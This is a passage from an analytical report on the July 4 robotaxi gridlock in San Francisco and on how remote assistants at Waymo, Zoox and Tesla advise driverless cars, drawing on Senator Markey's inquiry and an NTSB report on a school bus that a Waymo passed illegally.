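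The flat batteries are the only Waymo-specific cause that the company has confirmed. They are surprising because an electric car uses little energy while standing still. If a car has 80 kilowatt-hours of usable battery capacity, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning together draw 3 kilowatts, three hours in a jam would use 9 kilowatt-hours, or about 11% of that capacity. Even at 5 kilowatts, it would use less than 20%. On these assumptions, a car that ran flat probably entered the jam with a low charge, perhaps enough to return to a charging depot in normal traffic but not to idle all evening.

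Waymo has not published the cars' charge levels, so this remains a guess. If it is right, Waymo could fairly easily prevent the problem by keeping cars with a low charge away from events where the city has forecast long delays. A remote assistant cannot help once a car's battery is flat, because the car cannot move.

### Uber's letter

On July 14, Barmann described an email to the supervisors from Danielle Lam, Uber's head of local policy in California, which the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. Lam blamed Waymo for obstructing a few important roads. She wrote that where there are few ways in and out, "a few road obstructions can impact the entire transportation network". At 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less, the company's threshold for gridlock. She said this was twice as bad as on the Saturday of Fleet Week in October 2025, when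 an air show drew crowds to the same area.

Uber competes with Waymo in San Francisco, so it has an interest in this explanation. Its data show how slowly its drivers were moving but not why. The comparison with Fleet Week doesn't isolate Waymo's effect either, because the bridge closure and the evening crowd also differed. The figure is more useful for establishing the order of events. Traffic in the Presidio was already very slow half an hour before the first firework, while the immobilizations happened mainly toward the end of the show, according to Lurie's letter. Congestion probably came first, and the stuck Waymos then made it harder to clear.

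Lam's point about obstructions is still plausible, because if a line of Waymos fills Edie Road, nobody else can use it, whatever caused the first car to stop. In the statement Barmann quotes, Waymo did not dispute Uber's figures. It said it would "apply any learnings" to make its operations more resilient in major traffic disruptions.

### What Waymo did not disclose

An operator could have prepared for the show by setting an event no-go zone, a geofenced area closed to driverless cars for a set period around a planned event. It could also have limited how many cars it sent to the northern waterfront. In its statements to KQED, ABC7 San Francisco and Gazetteer SF, Waymo did not say whether it had done either. If there was a zone, it either did not cover the parts of the Presidio where cars got stuck or failed to keep cars out of them.

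Waymo said that a roadside assistance team "worked quickly" with local authorities to clear the cars, and that the company was in close contact with the city's Emergency Operations Center. It did not say how many people were on the team, when they arrived or how many cars they moved by hand. It is unclear what "quickly" means on an evening when other drivers reported waits of two or three hours. Tow trucks and roadside crews presumably had to get through the same traffic, which is a good reason to station them nearby before an event.

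Waymo did not disclose anything about its remote assistants, including how many were on duty, how many requests they received, how long cars waited for an answer, or whether the connections kept working. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether remote assistance failed on July 4 or the cars were in places where no advice could have helped.

New state rules had taken effect three days before the show. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) says they require a dedicated hotline that the operator answers within 30 seconds, two-way communication inside each car, and emergency geofencing. Neither Waymo nor the mayor's office said in July whether officials had used the geofencing that night.

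### The supervisors' inquiry

On July 7, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood sent a formal letter of inquiry to the mayor's office, the SFMTA, the Department of Emergency Management and the Fire Department, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Mahmood, who says he had to walk home for an hour because of the gridlock, asked how the departments had coordinated and how driverless cars had affected transit, emergency response and people leaving the event. He gave them two weeks to reply. He told KQED that the city still had no large-event protocol that was clearly working.

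Stephen Sherrill, whose district includes the Marina, asked for a hearing before the board's Government Audit and Oversight Committee. KALW (2026) reported that he planned to invite the SFMTA, the police and the Department of Emergency Management. The SFMTA promised to publish the results of its own review within a month.

Tilly Chang, who heads the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, described both efforts to her board in late July. In *Executive Director's Report*, Chang (2026) mentions meetings about lessons learned but gives no findings from the inquiry or a hearing. Mahmood's questions about emergency response are probably the most important. Lurie noted in his letter that no major emergency had occurred during the gridlock, so the departments could report bus delays but would have to estimate how the gridlock would have affected an ambulance.

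### "Prove it before you deploy it"

On July 16, Lurie wrote to Toks Omishakin, California's secretary of transportation. He had to turn to the state because the California Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles regulate driverless cars, and a mayor has little authority over the cars. Lurie had been one of Waymo's most prominent supporters, and in 2025 he had welcomed its cars onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars.

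In his letter, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited the July 4 gridlock and the blackout of December 2025, when Waymos were also immobilized. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, as quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). He described Waymos blocking key streets and "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill", with Muni shuttles stuck in the gridlock. He blamed the cars more than the evidence supports. His administration had planned the event, and his transport agency had already apologized for its part.

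His proposal is easier to defend than his account of the causes. He wants companies to show "through testing and exercises" that they can keep cars from remaining stranded in travel lanes, adjust operations in real time and give local agencies a clear view of what the fleet is doing (letter quoted in Alvarez, 2026, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*). The last column below gives examples of what such tests could measure, which do not come from the letter.

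| What a company would have to show | What happened on July 4 | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cars do not stay stranded in travel lanes | Some ran out of charge and waited for a tow | Minutes from a car stopping to the lane being clear, in traffic that also delays the tow truck |
| The company adjusts operations in real time | Stuck cars accumulated on Edie Road and in a parking area | How many more cars enter a street after the first three get stuck there |
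| Local agencies can see what the fleet is doing | Waymo would not say publicly how many cars had trouble | Whether city staff can see the location of every stopped car during the event |

The published parts of the letter set no pass marks, and the value of the tests would depend heavily on them. A company might clear a stalled car in ten minutes during a drill with five cars but fail to do so with fifty. No test can reproduce a crowd of 100,000, although regulators could require an exercise at a smaller event first. Battery reserves and the handling of published closures would be easier to check, because neither test needs a crowd.

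It is also unclear what a company that failed the tests would have to stop doing. Chang describes the tests as a condition for operating during major events, so failing would keep a company's cars off the streets for an evening. Alvarez describes them as a condition for launching or expanding a driverless service, which would make the penalty for failing far heavier. As Barmann noted, Lurie seems to have stopped short of asking for a ban on driverless cars at major events. Mandelman was pressing state regulators to consider one.

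Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend. The Super Bowl and the World Cup games took place in Santa Clara, about 40 miles south of San Francisco, and are limited evidence of how well Waymo can operate around a park with few exits beside a closed bridge. Waymo also did not say how many of its cars had needed help at those events.

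On July 28, Lurie appeared with Representative Kevin Mullin to support a federal bill on driverless cars and emergencies, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). GrowSF reports that the bill would require a live 24-hour hotline and give operators two minutes to comply with a geofence request from first responders. A geofence could stop more cars from entering a blocked street, but it would do little to help cars already boxed in there and nothing to help those with flat batteries.

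## What remote assistants do at Waymo, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo has not disclosed what its remote assistants did on July 4, but it has described their ordinary work in some detail. Much of that description dates from February 2026, when Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they use remote staff. All seven replied. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the software in Aurora's driverless trucks acts on a remote suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely", a principle that most of the companies share. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely.

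### One request from start to finish

Waymo's automated driving system has to recognize an ambiguous situation and send a question to a remote assistant, because the assistants do not watch a group of cars and wait for trouble. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, the system may send a question even when it could confidently proceed. But it might not send one if it misjudges a situation with high confidence.

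Waymo's 2024 explainer, *Fleet response*, gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car cannot determine which lane they are meant to close. The car sends a question, and Waymo's system matches it with an available assistant certified for that type of problem.

The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a three-dimensional drawing of what the car detects around it. If an object appears in the video but not in the drawing, the software has presumably missed it. The assistant can also rewind the video, for example to check whether a worker moved traffic cones a moment earlier.

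The answer can take several forms:

- **A check that has nothing to do with driving.** The assistant confirms that the car is empty or clean.
- **A reply to a question.** The assistant says which lane the cones close.
- **A change to the available lanes.** The assistant marks a lane as closed, which alters the car's path indirectly, or asks the car to use a particular lane.
- **A suggested path.** In the most complex cases the assistant proposes a route for the car to consider. Waymo's example is a narrow, blocked street where a truck needed to get through. The car does not normally drive on private driveways, and the assistant guided it in making more room for the truck.

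At some other companies, the car proposes a plan first. Motional's cars stop and send a description of the situation and a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. The replacement might be two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's assistants also approve choices their vehicles propose.

The car then decides how to use the answer. In the cone example, as Miller (2026) explains in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, the assistant might reply that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The system then checks whether it can see the left lane clearly and whether anything is standing in it. If the answer agrees with what the sensors detect, the car proceeds. Otherwise, it can ask again or stay where it is.

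In one case described in Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a route, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did so. Waymo (2026) also describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

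These checks should work well when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can measure, such as a cyclist's position. They offer less protection when the car requests help because its software could not resolve the question, since the software has little to check the reply against. A wrong reply can then get through, as one did when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus.

McNamara wrote that the average time from a request to receiving advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the assistant's thinking time. The car keeps planning while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers. When an exchange ends, the assistant returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any car. If the first car gets stuck again at the next corner, its request may therefore go to someone who has not seen the street.

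Even after receiving advice, a Waymo car may stop if its software determines that stopping is safest. It then either resumes by itself or waits for Waymo's roadside crew to drive it away. If the connection fails, the car is designed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

### The Event Response Team

Waymo gives its hardest cases to a smaller group called the Event Response Team. Its members are the company's most experienced assistants, and all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police officers and riders, arrange towing and collect the information that regulators require. An alert about a possible collision should reach the staff in about a tenth of a second, though the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation.

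This team is the most likely to deal with an officer standing beside a stopped car, so its size matters at an emergency scene. Waymo has not published the team's size, but says that about half of its remote assistants, including the whole team, work in the United States. If the same split applied to the roughly 70 people on duty at a given time, the team could have at most about 35 people on duty to cover every city.

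The team also has the only tool that lets Waymo's remote staff prompt a stopped car to move. A specially trained member can tell the car to roll forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo built the tool to move a stranded car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road from the adjacent lane, and said in February that nobody had used it outside training. It would be of little use in the situations this report mainly covers, because a crowded city street usually has no shoulder and Waymo's cars stopped using freeways altogether in November.

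### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave the first public figures on staffing. On February 17 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. Its 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

With 3,000 cars and 70 assistants on duty, there are about 43 cars per assistant. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet's four million weekly miles come to about 340 miles per assistant-hour. The fleet also completes about 34 rides per assistant-hour.

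Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* cites the first ratio as hard evidence against people who call these remote-controlled cars. That is a fair use of it. Nobody could steer 43 cars, even though many of them are parked or charging at any moment. (Four million miles a week works out at only 8 miles per hour for each car, averaged over day and night.)

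Neither figure shows how often the cars ask for help. Calculating that also requires knowing how long each request takes and what share of their time assistants spend waiting for requests, and Waymo has published neither number. The values below are made up, but all are consistent with 340 miles per assistant-hour.

| Time spent on each request | Share of the shift spent on requests | Requests answered per hour | Fleet miles per answered request |
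|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 50% | 120 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 30 | 11 |
| 60 seconds | 10% | 6 | 57 |
| 2 minutes | 5% | 1.5 | 227 |

The same staff could be answering a request every 3 miles or every 227 miles. These figures leave out requests that the car resolves before anyone replies, which Waymo says are the great majority. The figures would include checks for litter and forgotten passengers, which have little to do with driving ability. Some of the 70 people may also spend an hour on one collision. Waymo plans its staffing from forecasts by city and time of day, so the total presumably includes some spare capacity for when many cars need help at once.

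Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treated the figures as an important clue to how often cars need help. They would be more useful if Waymo published them regularly, because a rise in cars per assistant would suggest that each car needs less attention. By November the fleet had grown to the 4,488 cars covered by the recalls, but Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of assistants. If it still had 70 on duty, each would cover about 64 cars, while keeping the February ratio would take about 105 people. McNamara wrote that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, so the actual number on duty may be between 70 and 105.

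Comparisons with other countries also need care. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. A company following such a rule has to employ that many operators even if its cars rarely need help.

### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox calls its remote assistants tacticians and their work TeleGuidance. The arrangement resembles Waymo's in most respects. A Zoox vehicle sends a request for help, the tactician assesses the scene or suggests a path, and the automated driving system decides whether and how to follow it. Tacticians can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and they can see which action it plans to take next. Seeing the planned action could save time, because the tactician only has to agree if it is already the right one.

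Zoox also told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its tacticians are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more of them, move work to another center or reduce the number of vehicles available to riders. The last measure is the most interesting for a crowded event because it limits the demand for help, while the other two add capacity to meet it, but it would have to take effect before vehicles got stuck.

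Tesla gives its assistants more power over the car. They answer requests from the automated driving system or from a rider, and can talk to riders over a two-way audio link. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, lock and unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, and move it slowly a short distance forward or backward. If everything else has failed, they can take direct control. They can do this only if the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour and the automated driving system grants access, and they can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says direct control lets it quickly move a badly positioned car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

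Tesla disclosed this in its letter of March 26. At a Senate hearing on February 4, Tesla executive Lars Moravy had said that the controls for going, stopping and steering sit in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", as quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). He was talking about security and may have meant access by hackers, but his statement is hard to reconcile with the letter, or with two crashes that had already happened while Tesla's remote staff were driving.

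Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes those crashes and a third:

| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What happened under remote driving | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | The remote driver turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The employee on board asked for help with navigation | The remote driver went straight ahead into a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
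| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end street | The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

None of the reports mentions an injury. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Apparently the monitors either did not react in time or were not expected to. By November, Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote drivers in the company's crash reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026).

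Electrek observed that every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, but that is because crash reports leave out the occasions when a remote driver moved a car without trouble. Tesla does not publish how many remote interventions there are, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The cases do show that a low speed limit does not prevent collisions with fixed objects. It probably keeps the damage small, though hitting people in a crowd would do more harm than hitting a fence.

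The Cybercab has no manual controls and entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Remote driving is easier to justify for this car because a remote driver may be the quickest way to clear the lane when it cannot continue.

The evidence on China is thinner. Miller writes that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide employ remote operators who can drive the vehicles. McNamara also mentions remote driving by Chinese companies, but he works for a competitor. Neither gives a speed limit or crash record for remote driving, or says how often the companies have used it.

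### What Markey's investigation found

The Office of Senator Markey (2026) opened its inquiry on February 3 with a letter to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The letter complained that driverless-vehicle companies had made little public about their remote staff. Its 14 questions asked, among other things, how often staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long signals take. After further queries, the office published its conclusions as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All the information comes from the companies, and the investigators did not inspect any centers or measure any connections.

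The main finding of the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* is that all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive human help. In its letter, Waymo called the raw number "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, and also a trade secret that would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. These two arguments are hard to reconcile. A raw count would mislead if it combined cleanliness checks with suggested paths, but Waymo could solve that by publishing the two separately.

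Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that the share had since fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that its software has learned to get around such obstacles. But Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so the figures don't show whether its cars need help less often overall.

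The office also found that only Waymo uses remote assistants abroad. The company has centers in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and about half its assistants work in the Philippines. These workers need a valid Philippine driver's license, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. Outside contractors manage them under Waymo's supervision. The other six companies require a US license, except that Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

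Like Markey, Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had raised concerns, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The objections concern security, delay and knowledge of American roads. The concern about road knowledge is reasonable, since an assistant who misreads a sign can pass the mistake on to the car. But a US license test would not show whether someone can interpret an unfamiliar street from camera images within seconds. Waymo says it tests its assistants on each type of request and recertifies them every six months. Error rates for its American and Philippine centers would largely settle the matter, but Waymo has not published them.

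After completing the report, Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office also announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report.

### How much delay each kind of help can tolerate

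Latency is the delay between something happening at the car and the remote assistant seeing it, or between the assistant sending a response and the car receiving it. The companies gave Markey's office the following one-way figures.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 milliseconds | Not given |
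| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 milliseconds | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo argued in its letter that latency depends much less on physical distance than on the route a signal takes through the network. Its centers in Arizona and Michigan are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the extra 100 milliseconds for the Philippines undermines the claim. Both have a point. The Philippines are roughly 11,000 kilometers from California, and light travels about 200,000 kilometers per second in optical fiber, so distance alone accounts for at least 55 of those milliseconds.

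Whether those 100 milliseconds matter depends on what the person is doing. In remote driving, the picture has to reach the driver and the command has to travel back before the car responds. At 250 milliseconds each way, the round trip takes half a second. In that time, a car covers 2.2 meters at 10 miles per hour and 6.7 meters at 30 miles per hour, not counting the driver's reaction time. The report from Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only company in the inquiry that uses remote driving, did not disclose its latency. In its letter, Tesla says the car verifies the connection's quality before accepting commands.

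Remote assistance tolerates far more latency because the car does its own braking. The office's report acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for this kind of help, but it warns that "every second — or millisecond — counts". For Waymo, the seconds matter much more than the milliseconds. If an American assistant takes eight seconds to reply, a pedestrian walking at a normal pace covers about 11 meters in that time. Moving the work to the Philippines adds 0.2 seconds to the round trip, during which the pedestrian covers less than 30 centimeters. Either way, the car has to check the street again before it moves.

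The total time from request to answer, especially in the worst case, is therefore a more useful figure. Markey asked for both the average and the worst case, but Waymo said only that the average was a "matter of seconds". California's new limit on response times applies to calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars.

Response time also limits the kind of advice that can help in a crowd. A car that needs a gap of four to six seconds between pedestrians can't use an answer that takes eight seconds to arrive, because the gap will have closed. An assistant can still help with information that stays true for a while, such as telling the car that the street ahead is closed or that it should turn around while it has room.

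Markey's office makes a stronger argument about lost connections. Several companies say that a car that cannot reach an assistant will pull over and wait, but the office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without advice. The construction-site example from Brettin and colleagues raises the same problem.

### Advice or driving

Phil Koopman, who commented on the July 4 gridlock, thinks in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote assistants do part of the driving, though he accepts that they do not steer. He argues that if the car cannot tell the color of a traffic light and a person identifies it, that person has done something a driver has to do. Koopman says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

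At the February hearing, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, testified that the vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task, the standard term for the moment-to-moment work of driving, and that the assistant's guidance is just one additional input. Koopman objected that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it, and that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggested that a Waymo asking for help could be said to drop for a few tens of seconds to Level 2, at which a human driver has to supervise the automation constantly.

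In a letter about two weeks later, McNamara wrote that assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The letter also cited a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's practices met the definition of remote assistance in an industry guideline. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows the guideline, but it can't settle the dispute, because Koopman's complaint is about the industry's definition itself.

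Miller offers a different defense, comparing the cars to taxi drivers who radio their dispatchers when they are unsure of something. Nobody concludes that those drivers can't drive. Without remote assistance, he argues, a car that couldn't interpret a situation would either stop and block traffic or continue with too little information. This is a good argument for having remote assistants, but it leaves open who is responsible when one of them is wrong. A taxi driver who follows a dispatcher's bad advice is still a licensed person who can be held responsible for the result.

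*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SAE's J3016 standard, the dynamic driving task includes recognizing and classifying objects and events as well as controlling steering and speed. Telling a car that the light is green therefore seems to fit the standard's definition of remote driving, because it is part of that task, and also its definition of remote assistance, because it is information.

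Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by how the vehicle's system processes what the person sends. By that test, the traffic-light answer looks like assistance, since the car takes it as information and decides how to move. They also cite earlier work that counts classifying an object or interpreting a hand gesture as assistance. Tesla's nudge is harder to classify because it moves the car directly, but only briefly and without continuous steering. Shi and colleagues mention a proposed third category, remote intervention, for brief commands such as releasing a car to continue, ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn.

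Koopman's Level 2 label fits poorly, because a Level 2 driver must be ready to brake at any moment and a Waymo assistant cannot brake at all. His underlying point is stronger. When a car acts on an answer it cannot check, its safety at that moment depends on the person who gave the answer, whatever their job title. The job title still affects who needs a license, which country's rules apply and who is accountable after a crash. Koopman and Miller are closer on these questions than the titles of their papers suggest. Miller also thinks remote work across borders makes accountability and oversight difficult, and he criticizes the industry for saying too little about it.

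### Choosing between assistance and remote driving

Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that companies often choose between remote assistance and remote driving for the wrong reasons. Remote assistance is easier to add to an existing automated driving system because the person's input replaces only what the car failed to perceive, leaving the rest of the software unchanged. It also needs less demanding hardware. Hans and Walter think a company should first list the situations its vehicles can't handle alone, then ask which kind of help would resolve them.

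They do this for a driverless truck that travels mostly on highways. Remote assistance is enough at a weigh station, where the procedure is predictable and the main difficulty is understanding the staff. They think remote driving is better at roadworks and crash scenes because a person can take over the whole task and get through quickly. An assistant can help only after the truck has stopped, and the stop may disrupt traffic. Assistance also can't get the truck through a long stretch that it is unable to drive, such as several miles without lane markings.

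Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the paper is a reasoned comparison without experiments. Its claim that assistance always starts from a stop seems too strong for robotaxis. Waymo's cars can request help before they need to stop, and Motional says that most of its exchanges happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. But the paper does identify a real weakness of remote assistance, which is that an assistant can't make the car move if the automated driving system can't find a path it classifies as safe.

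A remote driver could get a car stuck at an emergency scene past that refusal. But Hans and Walter explain that remote driving may be unavailable there because it needs more bandwidth and a steadier connection than remote assistance does. Weak coverage can split the area where it works into disconnected patches. A large crowd can do the same for an evening by overloading the cell network, as may have happened around the Presidio on July 4. A company that relied on remote driving to clear its cars after a fireworks show would have to test the connection with the crowd present, or reserve network capacity that the crowd's phones could not use.

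## A remote assistant's wrong answer and the school bus

Remote assistance can also make a car move when it should stay stopped. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, sent a remote assistant a query about the bus, received a wrong answer and drove past. There was no crash. The main source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures but cannot order them.

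### What happened on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

1. The Waymo, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop.
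2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Five human drivers therefore broke the same law as the Waymo within a short time. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its query to the remote assistant. That is plausible, since moving traffic usually suggests that a bus isn't loading, and it could have misled the assistant too. But the NTSB's account does not explain why the car sent the query.

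Senator Markey's office, which cites the case in its report on remote staff, wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated video. The first seems unlikely because the assistant worked in Michigan. The second also seems unlikely because the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could be an answer to either. The NTSB has not yet published what the assistant saw, how long the answer took or what the assistant meant by it.

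### The investigations so far

The NTSB's investigation (HWY26FH007) is still open, and Waymo and the Austin school district are parties to it. After the agency determines the probable cause, it intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

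The investigation also covers other Austin incidents, including one on January 14 with a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another on March 25. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December 2025. The NTSB has described a remote assistant's wrong answer only in the January 12 case, so wrong answers may explain few of the other incidents.

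Much of the problem seems to be in the software. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a fault that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), could make them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The company told NHTSA it had finished the software update on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

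On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update, so the update clearly did not end the problem. It may still have had some effect, because most of NHTSA's evaluation period also came after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is mildly reassuring, though the period includes the summer vacation and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

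### Why an unsure car is badly placed to overrule the answer

All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made a weaker promise, writing that its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate".

These assurances are believable when the advice conflicts with what the sensors detect, as in Waymo's example of the cyclist. But on East Oltorf Street, the road ahead of the Waymo was apparently clear, so checking for collisions would have given the car no reason to reject the advice. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus because a child might step out, and by the time the car detects the child, it may be too late to brake.

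Waymo's onboard check against traffic law has a similar gap. Whether a car may pass depends on whether the bus is signaling, and that was the question the car had sent to the remote assistant. If the software treated the "No" as fact, the legal check would presumably have approved the path.

Shi and colleagues describe a related danger. In their framework, the automated driving system can still verify or override an assistant's contributions to its plan. But if the assistant tells the system that an area is drivable, the system may ignore an object it had already detected there, making it less able to avoid a collision. The researchers therefore want the assistant to keep watching whenever advice takes a car outside its operational design domain.

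Some simple arithmetic shows why the car's doubt matters. Let p be the car's estimate, before it asks, of the probability that the signals are active. If assistants get such questions wrong with probability e in either direction, the probability that the signals are active despite a "No" is:

p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

The table assumes that assistants are wrong 2% of the time. This rate is made up, because no company publishes its own.

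| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

A car that was 99% sure the signals were active would still consider them probably active after a "No", and could sensibly overrule it. But a car that sure has little reason to ask. The assistant's answer has the most influence when the car is unsure, which is when it has good reason to ask and is least able to check the answer. If the car starts at 50%, a single "No" leaves it 98% confident that it may go.

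Even 98% may not be enough. Suppose passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for one that isn't loading. The car should then go only if the probability of active signals is below about 0.1%, and a single "No" doesn't bring it that low in any row of the table. A well-designed car could therefore treat the answer as fallible evidence and keep waiting. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software weighs answers this way.

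### How well people understand a scene through cameras

Remote assistants usually have to make sense of a street they have not seen before. No experiment described here measures how long that takes for a question like the one in Austin, but several measure something similar.

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness, and mental workload*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested 37 experienced drivers in a simulator. An automated shuttle had stopped at a busy junction because it had lost contact with the traffic light. Participants watched the oncoming traffic, waited for a suitable gap and pressed a button to let the shuttle turn left. Each did this 24 times, in clear weather or in fog that cut visibility to 25 meters. In half the trials, the display drew boxes around the relevant road users.

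The average decision took 23.5 seconds without the boxes and 28.3 seconds with them, and the shortest took 7.4 seconds. These times include waiting for a gap, so identifying a school bus should be quicker. Still, they suggest that an assistant who has to judge moving traffic needs longer than the "matter of seconds" in which Waymo says its cars receive advice on average.

In fog, the boxes cut the average on the researchers' collision measure from 0.41 to 0.11. Some individual scores reached 1.5, so these averages can't be read as percentages of trials. Participants also rated the mental demand lower, at 12.5 on a 21-point scale, down from 17.6. In clear weather, the published averages imply almost no difference in collisions. It was clear in Austin that morning, so this kind of display might not have prevented the mistake, although a box around a stop arm is a different aid from a box around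 an oncoming car.

Schrank and colleagues conclude that deciding quickly makes remote assistants' choices less safe, and they advise against time limits. Their evidence suggests this but doesn't establish it. The boxes made people both slower and safer, perhaps because they took more care. But the boxes may have improved safety for some other reason, and slowed people only because they took time to process. The participants also weren't professionals, and their bad choices couldn't hurt anyone.

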